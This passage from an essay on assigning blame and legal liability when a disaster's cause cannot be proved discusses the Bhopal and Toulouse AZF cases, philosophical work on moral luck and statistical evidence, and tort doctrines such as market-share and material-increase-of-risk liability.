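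Much of the argument came from people with an interest in the answer. Union Carbide pressed the sabotage theory while a New York judge was preparing to decide whether American courts should hear the victims' claims. The Indian government wanted to prove that the plant was badly designed. The company's own research director in Bhopal told the Los Angeles Times that "both sides have to say what they are saying." JPT's *Bhopal*, a 2014 article by a former Union Carbide employee, says pressure calculations rule out the pipe-washing account, but it takes those calculations from Kalelkar, whose work the company commissioned. Macleod concludes that it is now too late to be sure, because nobody investigated thoroughly and independently while the evidence was fresh.

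### Comparing the failures with the explanations

The table applies step 3 to six failures. Its marks are judgements based mainly on the engineering details in Macleod and JPT.

| Failure | Pipe washing | Sabotage | Slow contamination | Confused hose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spade in the pipe during washing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overfilled tank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refrigeration shut down | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
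| Flare disconnected | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Scrubber idle | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No prompt public warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most rows have the same mark in every column because the four accounts differ only up to the moment water entered the tank. After that, the same gas escaped through the same equipment into the same city. A failure that mattered after that point therefore matters under all four accounts, but the missing spade matters only if the water came from the pipe washing.

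The MIC tank at Bhopal should have been less than half full. Macleod puts it at over 80 percent full and JPT at about 70. If 42 tonnes filled 70 to 80 percent of the tank, half a tank would have been 26 to 30 tonnes. Had the limit been obeyed, the tank would have held roughly 30 to 40 percent less MIC, and the disaster would have been smaller but still very serious.

**Refrigeration.** The cooling system was meant to keep the MIC at about 30°F, just below freezing, so that any reaction would be slow. Macleod thinks that the system, together with reliable temperature gauges, might have given operators time to prevent the release. Managers had shut it down months before the release. Macleod says they did this to save money, while JPT says they did it for safety after the pump's seals leaked. Their reason affects how much blame they deserve, but the shutdown left the tank equally warm in either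 case.

**The flare**, a tower for burning escaping gas, was missing a section of the pipe leading to it. Macleod believes a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm or possibly prevented it. JPT is more cautious, because so much water may have overwhelmed the safeguards even if they had been working.

Gas leaving the tank passed through a scrubber, which was supposed to neutralise it with caustic soda. Macleod says the scrubber was off, but JPT found conflicting reports. The gas was probably flowing at four to five times the rate the scrubber could handle, so the scrubber might have done little even if it was running. Finding out how the water got in would not settle whether the scrubber could have helped, because that depends on its capacity.

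**The public warning.** The company raised no alarm in the surrounding neighbourhoods and did not inform the civil authorities until about two hours after the release began. Varadarajan thought most of the deaths and injuries could have been avoided if people had known to cover their faces with wet cloths. None of the company's employees on duty died, which JPT attributes to their knowing the wind direction. This is good evidence that information would have saved lives outside the plant too.

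The safeguards should be judged together as well as individually. Suppose that the refrigeration, the flare and a properly filled tank would each have had a 40 percent chance of preventing most of the deaths. If those chances were independent, there would have been a 78 percent chance that at least one worked. They were probably not independent, since a release large enough to defeat one safeguard would strain the others. But the same company controlled all of them, so it can't excuse each missing safeguard by arguing that that one might have failed anyway. JPT suggests that different people may have disabled the safeguards at different times, and that perhaps nobody knew they were all out of action. If so, the company also failed to make anyone responsible for keeping track.

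People outside the company were responsible for some of the failures that matter under every account. Many of the victims lived in a shantytown against the factory fence, on land meant to be a buffer. JPT reports that the company tried several times to have the shantytown cleared and that local politicians protected the residents, who were voters. Macleod adds that the factory stood close to the old town.

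### The sabotage defence

In 1985 Union Carbide argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts. This is partly true, because a determined saboteur who knows a plant well can disable its safeguards before attacking it. But the worker in the company's account only attached a hose to a tank. He did not overfill the tank, shut down the refrigeration or disconnect the flare. A flare burns gas whether someone released it deliberately or by accident. The company's defence would be much stronger if he had defeated working safeguards.

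JPT was written by a former employee who accepts the company's account of the water and thinks sabotage was the likely cause. It still concedes that the accident came largely from failing to run the plant as its designers intended.

Sabotage would matter for other decisions. The saboteur would deserve blame that nobody deserves under the other accounts. In many legal systems, a careless party can also escape liability for what follows if someone else's deliberate act intervenes. But that rule is less helpful to a company if, as Macleod describes the operator's responsibility, its duty was to keep a poison on its site whatever set it off.

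In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government, which was acting for the victims, for $470 million. It had earlier offered $300 million. Families received about $3,000 for each certified death, or roughly five years' wages, and people with proven injuries received about $1,000. Macleod considers the sum wholly inadequate. It was based on an underestimate of the dead and injured and included nothing for cleaning up the site. Officials were still settling claims in 2004.

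In 2010 a court convicted eight former executives of the Indian company, one of whom had already died, of causing death by negligence. The other seven received the maximum sentence of two years in prison and fines of about $2,100, and were immediately released on bail to appeal. The negligence charge suits the evidence, because the neglected safeguards mattered no matter how the water got in.

### The explosion at Toulouse

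On 21 September 2001, more than 300 tonnes of reject ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, in south-west France, leaving a crater seven metres deep. The factory belonged to Grande Paroisse, a subsidiary of the oil company Total. BARPI records 31 deaths: 21 at the factory, one at a neighbouring site and nine elsewhere. Some accounts give 30, the official count six months after the explosion. *A review on Toulouse accident trials* (Dechy, Gyenes and Merad, 2018) explains that the total depends partly on how long after the blast a death can occur and still count.

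Three days after the Toulouse explosion, and less than two weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the prosecutor Michel Bréard told reporters that the explosion was 99 percent likely to have been an accident. He may well have been right, but he could hardly have had evidence for such a precise figure so soon. According to Dechy and colleagues, his statement made many people doubt that the investigation was objective. In August 2002, 65 percent of the city's residents still thought the explosion was an attack.

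In their final report of 2006, the court's experts attributed the explosion to a chemical accident. They thought subcontractors had mistakenly mixed waste from a chlorine compound, made elsewhere at the factory, with waste ammonium nitrate. With a little moisture, the two can form trichloramine, an unstable explosive that could have set off the rest of the pile. Workers had delivered the last load to the building less than half an hour before the blast.

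Total's lawyers and some outside experts called the experts' tests unrealistic. Other theories included an underground electrical arc, a gas explosion at a nearby plant and old military explosives in the soil. Guiochon (2020), in *On the catastrophic explosion of the AZF plant in Toulouse*, suggests that pollution caused arcs on a power line, which disturbed the computers controlling nearby plants and led to a chain of explosions ending with a Second World War bomb under the factory. He calls this explanation tentative, and like the cable theory in the Nulty case, it requires a series of unlikely events. His complaint that investigators ignored strange events before the blast is more persuasive, because some witnesses heard two explosions and others noticed electrical disturbances.

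### The Toulouse trials and appeals

Prosecutors charged the factory's former director, Serge Biechlin, and Grande Paroisse with manslaughter. In November 2009 the criminal court in Toulouse acquitted both. *Factory Chief Acquitted Over AZF Disaster That Killed 31* (Sommazi and Decorse, 2009) reported that the court cited "reasonable doubt" because it had no direct proof that they were responsible. According to The Connexion, the mayor said the ruling seemed to make the factory's bosses "morally guilty but legally innocent".

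The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, not with the 100 percent certainty that Dechy and colleagues describe. They are right, though, that the victims chose a harder route by pursuing a criminal case, because a civil court would probably have accepted the most likely explanation.

The court of appeal in Toulouse convicted both defendants in September 2012. *Court Convicts in Deadly 2001 Factory Blast* reports that the presiding judge said the chemical explanation had been "demonstrated indisputably". The court blamed Biechlin for failing to train and supervise the subcontractors properly. It fined Grande Paroisse €225,000, the maximum, and Biechlin €45,000. It also sentenced him to three years in prison. Cour de cassation (2013), a ruling by France's highest criminal court, shows that two of those years were suspended, not all three as Dechy and colleagues state.

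That ruling concerned Biechlin's challenge to the law under which the court had convicted him. In France, a person who directly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter through simple carelessness. Someone who contributed only indirectly is guilty only if they committed a more serious fault, one that exposed others to a particularly grave risk of which the contributor could not have been unaware. Biechlin argued that this standard was too vague to be constitutional. The judges disagreed and pointed out that the rule treats indirect contributors more leniently than direct ones.

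In January 2015 the same court annulled the convictions. It found that one of the appeal judges had links to a victims' association, which cast doubt on her impartiality. Dechy and colleagues say the court also found the evidence lacking.

The case had been weak from the start because it depended on a failure that mattered under only one explanation. The subcontractors' poor training may have contributed to the 31 deaths if they mixed incompatible waste, but better training would have made no difference if an electrical arc or a bomb set off the pile.

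At the third trial, in Paris in 2017, the prosecutor argued that the factory's bad practices and breaches of safety law had created all the conditions for an accident, and he no longer relied on proof of the chemical reaction. On 31 October the court convicted both defendants again, giving Biechlin a 15-month suspended sentence and a €10,000 fine, and Grande Paroisse the maximum fine. Dechy and colleagues interpret the judgment as resting on indirect causation, without certainty that management's faults had caused the deaths. The sociologist Annie Thebaud-Mony (2019), in *Para cuando la condena de los crimenes por envenenamiento en el trabajo*, reports that the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction on 17 December 2019, more than 18 years after the explosion.

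The Paris prosecutor's argument resembles the four-step method but is easier to abuse, because "conditions for an accident" can describe almost any badly run factory, including many that never explode. To satisfy step 3, a prosecutor must name a particular failure and show that it made the disaster worse under each explanation that has not been ruled out. Whether it is fair to blame someone merely for creating a risk is a separate question.

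Some failures at Toulouse mattered whatever caused the explosion. The factory kept hundreds of tonnes of reject nitrate in one building, its safety study did not consider that the pile might explode, and people lived too close to it. These failures are harder to blame on a factory director. Dechy and colleagues say that officials and the company had negotiated safety distances that were too small, and that many nearby homes were there before planning controls took effect.

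Residents who tried to hold the State responsible ultimately failed. In Cour administrative d'appel de Bordeaux (2013), one couple claimed €20,000. The court found the State partly responsible and awarded three claimants €1,250 each, but France's highest administrative court reversed that decision in December 2014.

Compensation for most victims did not depend on these verdicts. Total agreed to pay for all the damage and says it spent €2.5 billion. Insurers received about 75,000 claims. Some people still waited a long time for their money, and BARPI notes that dozens of victims still had unrepaired windows when winter began.

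### Changing the rules while the cause is in dispute

France changed its safety rules before there was a verdict. In July 2003, almost three years before the court's experts finished their report, it passed a law requiring prevention plans for the land around its most dangerous industrial sites. Officials can use these plans to restrict building or to buy out homes. By the end of 2016 they had drawn up 394 plans affecting 825 towns and villages. France also roughly doubled its number of inspectors, to 1,400, and extended emergency planning to cover the worst case. In 2003 the European Union changed how its Seveso rules for hazardous sites classify ammonium nitrate, to take account of reject material.

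People still disagree about how far France has kept to the principle of separating factories from homes. In 2025 the authorities approved a new plant near the AZF site to make the active ingredient of paracetamol. *25 ans après AZF, que reste-t-il du « Plus jamais ça » ?* (Maurice, 2026), an essay by a local Green politician, objects that the plant is a Seveso site only about 800 metres away. The distance alone does not show that the plant is unsafe, since that depends on what it stores and what could go wrong there.

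Dechy and colleagues raise a serious objection to learning from a disputed cause. If investigators have the wrong explanation, they may spend money on precautions that would not have helped and neglect the ones that would. Dechy and colleagues admit this may have happened at Toulouse, where nobody seems to have taken precautions against an underground electrical arc.

They recommend taking precautions against every plausible cause, in proportion to how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Training workers not to mix dangerous chemicals is worthwhile even if nobody mixed them at Toulouse, because somebody could do so elsewhere. Keeping stockpiles smaller and farther from homes is even more likely to help, because it limits the damage from an explosion whatever starts it, including causes investigators have not thought of.

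These precautions do less to prevent an explosion, so investigators still have good reason to look for the trigger. The list of failures may also be incomplete. Dechy and colleagues expect that some of the underlying causes at Toulouse will never be known. They point out that investigators in 2001 did not routinely examine how a company's organisation contributed to an accident.

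## Deciding whether blame is fair without a proven causal link

The Toulouse prosecutors had to connect the managers' faults with the deaths, because manslaughter requires contributing to a death. Moral blame may not need that connection, since most people blame a drunk driver even if he gets home without harming anyone.

The usual argument for blaming conduct regardless of its outcome has two premises, and two conclusions follow from them.

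1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
2. Nobody who takes a risk controls whether it turns into harm.
3. Two people who are equally reckless therefore deserve equal blame, even if only one of them causes harm.
4. An investigator who can prove recklessness therefore doesn't need to prove that it caused the disaster before blaming someone for it.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 explains some ordinary excuses. As Dana Nelkin notes in *Moral Luck* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004), people stop blaming a woman for stepping on their toes once they learn that someone pushed her.

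Other ordinary judgements conflict with it. In *Moral Luck*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a little to reproach himself for, although he was just as negligent. Nagel calls it moral luck when people judge someone for something that depended largely on factors beyond their control.

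Nagel thinks premise 1 is part of how people naturally judge each other, and he doesn't conclude that it is false. But he thinks applying it consistently would leave almost nothing to judge. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and nobody chooses their own temperament. A factory manager accused of recklessness could likewise point to his upbringing and his job. If lack of control excuses him from blame for the explosion, he can ask why it doesn't also excuse his recklessness.

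The philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López answers that we should accept moral luck only where blame would be impossible without it. People couldn't blame anyone if they had to ignore everything that circumstances had shaped, but they can ignore outcomes and still judge conduct. Michael Otsuka instead weakens premise 1. He thinks people deserve blame only if they could have avoided deserving any. The woman who was pushed still has an excuse, but a reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving carefully. Otsuka thinks the driver may therefore deserve more blame if he kills a dog than if he gets home safely. Step 3 doesn't follow from Otsuka's version of premise 1.

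Premise 2 is easier to defend. Michael Moore objects that a gunman who hits his target was in control in the ordinary sense, even though he didn't control the wind. Likewise, a company that ran a 90 percent risk of an explosion could hardly call the explosion bad luck. But the argument requires only that luck explain why equally reckless people have different outcomes. If ten companies each ran a 90 percent risk and nine of them had explosions, the tenth would deserve no credit for avoiding one.

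Defenders of the argument must still explain why Nagel's driver would feel so much worse about killing a child. Many borrow an idea from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver running over a child through no fault of his own. The lorry driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sorrow and may include a wish to make amends. People would think less of him if he felt nothing, but they don't think he did wrong. Perhaps Nagel's driver, whose brakes were bad, should likewise feel worse if he kills someone, even though he is no more to blame than if he had killed no one. Moore replies that anyone who accepts that Nagel's driver should blame himself more has no good reason to deny that he is more to blame.

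### Punishment as a lottery

Criminal law often punishes results, and murder usually carries a heavier sentence than attempted murder. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the American philosopher David Lewis looks for a justification for this difference. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy and try equally hard to kill, but only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and dangerous, and a heavier penalty for success adds no deterrence, because people who shoot to kill don't separately choose whether to succeed.

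The best justification Lewis can find is that the system works as a lottery. He builds it up in stages:

- A court sentences everyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death that they imposed. A man who gave his victim an 80 percent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
- The court replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime. The man dies if the stand-in victim dies.
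- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. The man dies if his victim died, and otherwise serves a short prison sentence.

The last stage is the familiar system, at least where murder carries the death penalty. On this account, Dee is no guiltier than Dum and has only lost the lottery. Lewis suspects the lottery is unjust but admits he doesn't understand why.

Suppose everyone agrees that a company exposed its neighbours to a 40 percent risk of death, but nobody knows whether the company's conduct or something else killed them. Lewis treats punishment as a lottery whose result depends on whether the act caused the harm. On his account, a court would know how guilty the company was but not which penalty it had drawn. The court should choose the lighter penalty, because the heavier one depends on a fact that nobody has proved.

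### Causing a death as a further wrong

Opponents of the argument think that killing someone is worse than endangering them, even when luck makes the difference. Nagel writes that "how things turn out determines what he has done". Someone who leaves a baby alone in a running bath knows, while racing back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have only been careless if it hasn't. Lewis himself concedes in a footnote that Dee violated his victim's right not to be harmed as well as the right not to be endangered, while Dum violated only the right not to be endangered.

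Michael Zimmerman replies by separating how much someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. Dee is responsible for a death and Dum isn't, but they may be equally blameworthy. Matt Talbert supports this with a case in which two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers disagree about how much each assassin contributed to the death. Talbert points out that we can decide how blameworthy the assassins are without settling that dispute, which suggests that the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect their blameworthiness.

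I find neither side's case decisive, but an investigator can do a good deal without choosing between them.

If causing harm adds to blame, then someone proved reckless deserves at least the blame for endangering people, and any further blame must wait for proof that they killed someone. Without that proof, the bereaved may never learn whether to resent a neighbour for killing someone or only for being careless. This uncertainty doesn't matter to those who judge conduct alone, because they think a reckless person deserves the same blame whether or not anyone died as a result.

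### How strong the evidence must be

Even blame for recklessness requires evidence about who was reckless. A high probability may not be enough if it comes only from statistics about a group.

The standard example comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Suppose 1,000 people watch a match at a stadium that sold 200 tickets, and nobody recorded who paid. Each spectator is 80 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. That easily meets the civil standard, so the owner could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including 200 against people who had bought tickets. If only 50 people had paid, the probability would be 95 percent, above the 90 percent that American judges on average equate with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Convicting everyone would then mean convicting 50 innocent people.

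Lara Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, compares cases in which the less probable accusation seems fairer. In the first, a blue bus hits a car at night, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the city's blue buses. In the second, a green bus hits a car, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. Buchak's other pair of cases concerns a phone stolen from a room that held only Jake and Barbara.

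| Accused | Evidence | Probability | Does the accusation seem fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bus Company | It runs 80% of the blue buses | 80% | No |
| Green Bus Company | An eyewitness who is right 75% of the time | 75% | Yes |
| Jake | Men are (hypothetically) ten times as likely to steal phones | 91% | No |
| Jake | An eyewitness who is right 90% of the time | 90% | Yes |

In Buchak's bus cases, the statistical evidence holds up slightly better than the testimony when a new witness contradicts it, so fragility can't be what is wrong with it. Buchak adds a witness to each case who is also right 75 percent of the time and names the other company. The odds against the Blue Bus Company, which rest on statistics, fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a 57 percent probability. The odds against the Green Bus Company, which rest on testimony, fall from 3:1 to 1:1, a 50 percent probability.

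Buchak concludes that blame depends on belief, which is different from high confidence. People should blame someone only if they believe that person did wrong, and then in proportion to how serious the wrong was, without discounting for the chance that they are mistaken. Someone who is 99 percent sure that a friend stole a chocolate bar, and believes it, feels mildly indignant. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the friend robbed a hungry orphan should feel no indignation yet, even though the robbery may count for more when each wrong is weighted by its probability.

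A plausible reason for the difference is that the theft may have caused a witness's report or a guilty look. If Jake hadn't taken the phone, he probably wouldn't look guilty, but he would still be a man. Buchak maintains that nobody may blame a person based on group statistics alone, even if 99.9 percent of the group steal.

*Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in the Florida State University Law Review, however, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction. A court that followed the statistics would make about 20 mistakes in 100 cases like the blue bus, fewer than the 25 or so it would make by following the witness in 100 cases like the green bus. But all 20 mistakes would fall on the Blue Bus Company, which would pay for every accident while its rival paid for none. A court could divide the damages instead, although it is harder to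 divide blame.

Another reply is that blaming someone on statistical evidence is bad but can be outweighed, like other harms. Buchak answers that it is forbidden, not just bad. Her answer rests on an intuition about extreme cases, and readers who would blame someone who is 99.9 percent likely to be responsible have little reason to accept it.

David Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, share the intuition but doubt the usual explanations for it. They think that saying everyone deserves to be treated as an individual merely restates the puzzle, and they point out that a doctor who ignored statistics when diagnosing a patient would be negligent. In earlier work with Talia Fisher, they defended the courts' reluctance by appealing to incentives, since a spectator who expects to lose in court whether or not he pays has no reason to buy a ticket.

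The doctor's case suggests how to use such evidence after a disaster. If most past epidemics came from animals, that is a good reason to make wildlife markets safer, but not to resent the traders in Wuhan. Or suppose one of six operators used a shared password to open a dam's gates, and five of the six work for one contractor. If nothing else distinguishes them, there is an 83 percent chance that one of the contractor's employees did it. Investigators should probably start with the contractor, but they have no grounds yet for blaming it. They can blame whoever let six people share a password without knowing which of the six opened the gates.

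### Many hands

Blame can be hard to assign within an organisation even when the records survive. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he prefers to judge individuals by what they helped to cause and how willingly they did it.

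Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that people often group under Thompson's label. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Bhopal looks more like fragmentation, because one manager might be responsible for the overfilled tank and another for the refrigeration, even if neither was responsible for the whole disaster.

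People can also deserve blame for a contribution that seems too small to matter. Suppose a board of five votes unanimously to cancel a safety test. Each director can truthfully say that the test would have been cancelled without their vote. But any three votes were enough, so each director helped to cancel the test, just as each arsonist's fire helped to burn down the house.

Thompson's approach, which asks what each person helped to cause, can still be used when nobody knows what caused a disaster. Investigators can often show who caused a dangerous condition without showing that the condition caused the deaths. They can prove that the directors cancelled the test even if they never learn whether the test would have found the fault.

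Junior staff are harder to judge because they may have had little power to change anything. According to *Restoring Responsibility*, a review of Thompson's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson places most of the responsibility on the people who design institutions. Junior officials bear some too, depending on what an average official could have accomplished in their position. This limit is sensible, but it could set a very low standard in an organisation where the average official never objects to anything.

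### Learning machines

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a different problem. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither can predict what it will do, and Matthias concludes that neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains that, if he is right, it may be unjustified to hold anyone responsible when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.

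Developers can be responsible for a machine's behaviour even if they couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground knows that it might bite a child, even if he can't predict which one. Likewise, a developer may know that a certain kind of error is likely without being able to predict the particular error. A developer who releases the machine anyway chooses to take that risk. The more often learning machines behave unexpectedly, the harder it becomes to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

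Matthias also treats moral responsibility and liability together, although the law can make owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. His argument is strongest when developers tested a machine carefully and nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of failure. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but Williams's lorry driver may not deserve blame either.

### Outcome bias and scapegoats

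Anyone who judges conduct after a catastrophe already knows how it ended. In the five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good.

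The first study had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people. In the original, each participant judged both good and bad outcomes, but the new team showed different outcomes to different people and also asked them how responsible the decision-maker was. The cases were hypothetical, and a real disaster, whose victims the judge may have met, could well have a stronger effect.

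An outcome can be evidence of how carefully people acted. Suppose one chemical plant in five is reckless, and reckless plants are three times as likely to explode. An explosion then raises the probability that a plant was reckless from 20 percent to 43 percent, though it was still more likely careful than reckless. Once investigators have good records of how the plant operated, the explosion adds much less evidence. The students in Baron and Hershey's study already had all the relevant information, so the outcome should not have changed their judgments.

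Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compared two cases differing only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more if the harm was worse, mostly because they judged that agent more negligent. An inquiry might therefore reduce this effect by comparing a plant that exploded with similar plants that didn't, and asking whether its managers behaved worse. It could also ask outside experts to assess a file that ends just before the disaster, though this won't work if they recognise the case.

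Public anger can distort judgement further. Lewis describes a society that sheds guilty blood because its gods are angry about innocent blood. He observes that the explanation still makes sense if "the public" or "the victim's kin" replaces the gods. Punishing someone to appease angry people might be prudent, but that wouldn't make the punishment just. Scapegoating means choosing someone to blame because people want a culprit, whatever the evidence shows about that person's conduct. The risk of scapegoating is greatest when the cause is unknown, because there is no established explanation to clear someone wrongly blamed.

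### What each position permits

Both sides of the debate about moral luck permit blame for recklessness that investigators can prove. An inquiry can call managers reckless for running a tank of poison without refrigeration, but it should not say they killed people unless it has evidence of that too. Someone who thinks high probability is enough may also blame the managers for deaths they probably caused. On Buchak's view, no one should blame them for the deaths without evidence that supports believing they caused them.

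Obstruction is often easier to establish than the cause of the disaster. If an official shreds maintenance records to mislead investigators, witnesses or copies may prove who did it. The official controlled that act and deserves blame for it, even if the records would have shown that the plant was safe. But the blame is for obstruction, and the shredding doesn't prove that the official's employer caused the disaster.

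Even when the evidence supports neither accusation, each of the dam's six operators can have a duty to say where they were that night and who else knew the password. A developer whose machine failed in a way that nobody foresaw can likewise have a duty to tell the public how it was tested, without deserving any blame. An honest answer may clear them or reveal something they should have done differently, and refusing to answer can itself be wrong.

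## Choosing a liability rule when causation cannot be proved

Unlike a duty to explain, a duty to pay damages usually requires proof of causation, so courts need a rule for claims in which nobody can prove the cause.

Victims should first check whether they need a special rule. If one failure contributed to the harm under every explanation, as the company's failure to warn the public did at Bhopal, they can sue over that failure under the ordinary rule. They need a special rule when there is no such failure, or when it caused only part of the harm.

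### All or nothing

Under the ordinary rule, a claimant recovers full damages if they show that the defendant's wrongful conduct more likely than not caused the harm, and otherwise recovers nothing, as happened to the owners of the *Popi M*. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that this rule makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for damage they did cause.

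Claimants can sometimes meet the standard with statistics. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 would get a certain cancer anyway, and a chemical raises the number to 25. The chemical then accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, so the chance that it caused any given case is 60 percent. If the chemical raised the number only to 15, the chance would be 33 percent and every claim would fail. English lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test, because the probability passes 50 percent once the risk more than doubles. In the Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), all sides agreed that asbestos had caused James Heneghan's lung cancer, because a lifetime of exposure at work had raised his risk more than fivefold.

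Oliphant's *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty* (2016) collects the main objections to the ordinary rule. The difference between a 50 and a 51 percent probability can decide whether a victim receives full compensation or nothing. A company whose carelessness never doubles the background risk can also remain careless without ever paying damages.

### Shifting the burden of proof

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men. Both men fired toward him at a bird from 75 yards away, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. The pellet in his eye, which did most of the damage, came from one of the two guns, but nobody could tell which. Each man was no more than 50 percent likely to have fired it, just short of the ordinary standard of proof, which requires more than 50 percent.

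In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable for all the damage. Since both had been careless towards Summers, the judges thought it was up to each of them "to absolve himself if he can". Lawyers call this alternative liability. Summers could collect the full amount from either man, who could then try to recover a share from the other. Germany's civil code has a similar rule. Oliphant considers the reasons for it close to overwhelming, because the victim has certainly suffered a wrong and the only people who might have to pay have certainly behaved wrongly.

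The rule applies only if the claimant shows that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm. If one hunter had fired safely, Summers could not have used the rule against the other. It also would not help a claimant suing the six dam operators who share a password, because five of them may have done nothing wrong.

### Market share

From the 1940s until 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer ten or more years later. One of them, Judith Sindell, had a malignant tumour removed from her bladder but could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had sold DES, all using the same formula.

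Sindell could not rely on the hunters' rule, because it was possible that none of the five companies in her appeal had made the pills that harmed her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California therefore created a new rule. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, in this case DES, each must pay a percentage of her damages equal to its share of the market. A company avoids liability if it proves that it could not have made the pills. One had already done so by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

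Suppose 1,000 daughters with equal injuries sue, and one company sold 20 percent of the pills. The company pays a fifth of each woman's damages, which adds up to full compensation for 200 women. It injured about that many, although most of its money goes to women whose mothers took another company's pills.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay a woman even though it very probably had nothing to do with her illness, and that nobody had defined a "substantial" share. The Supreme Court of California later decided that a manufacturer's 10 percent share of national sales was not enough. The rule works only for products that are practically identical. If one company's pills had been twice as dangerous as another's, sales would be a poor guide to how many people each company had injured.

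Oliphant points out that each hunter was liable for the whole loss and each DES manufacturer only for a share, even though the case for making the manufacturers pay is stronger. Every DES claimant was a victim of somebody's wrong, and every large manufacturer almost certainly injured someone, whereas one of the hunters hurt nobody.

### Increasing a risk

British judges took a different approach, starting with *McGhee v National Coal Board* in 1973. James McGhee worked in a brick kiln whose owner provided no showers, so he cycled home each day covered in dust and developed dermatitis. Doctors agreed that washing at work would have reduced his risk, but could not say it would have prevented the dermatitis. The House of Lords held the employer liable because it had materially increased his risk.

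The Lords returned to the idea in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002. The claimants' cases concerned workers with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos nearly always causes. Several careless employers had exposed each worker to asbestos, and doctors could not tell whose fibres had started the disease. The Court of Appeal had rejected the claims, but according to the Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, the Lords unanimously reversed it. They held that a claimant need only prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

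The House of Lords had not settled how much each employer should pay until *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006). The case concerned a man who had breathed asbestos while working for a company that later became insolvent, while working for the defendant, and while self-employed. The Lords made the defendant pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, so victims whose other employers had gone out of business would lose part of their damages.

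Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any employer who wrongfully and materially increased the risk is liable for the whole loss. An employer who pays can claim contributions from the other liable employers, or from a compensation scheme if those employers are insolvent.

In the *Sienkiewicz* case, Enid Costello's employer had added 18 percent to the asbestos she would have breathed from the ordinary air, which made up about 15 percent of her total exposure. The ordinary air was therefore much more likely to have caused her mesothelioma. Under the usual rule her employer would have paid nothing, but it had to pay full damages.

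The Act does not cover lung cancer, so James Heneghan's son could not rely on it. He sued six of his father's former employers, who together accounted for 35.2 percent of the asbestos his father had breathed. The trial judge awarded him 35.2 percent of the full damages of £175,000, or £61,600. The Court of Appeal upheld the award. It refused to assume that each employer's asbestos had helped to cause the cancer, since one employer accounted for only 2.5 percent of the exposure. Silica dust is different because it builds up in the lungs and makes silicosis steadily worse, so every employer who contributes dust contributes some of the harm.

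British courts have kept this exception narrow, though its boundaries are unclear. The House of Lords acknowledged in *Barker* that each judge in *Fairchild* had described the limits in slightly different terms.

### Loss of a chance

Another option is to treat the lost chance itself as the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The mistake delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months and reduced his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 percent. He had probably been incurable from the start, so he could not prove that the mistake had deprived him of a cure. He asked for damages for the reduced chance, and a narrow majority of the House of Lords refused.

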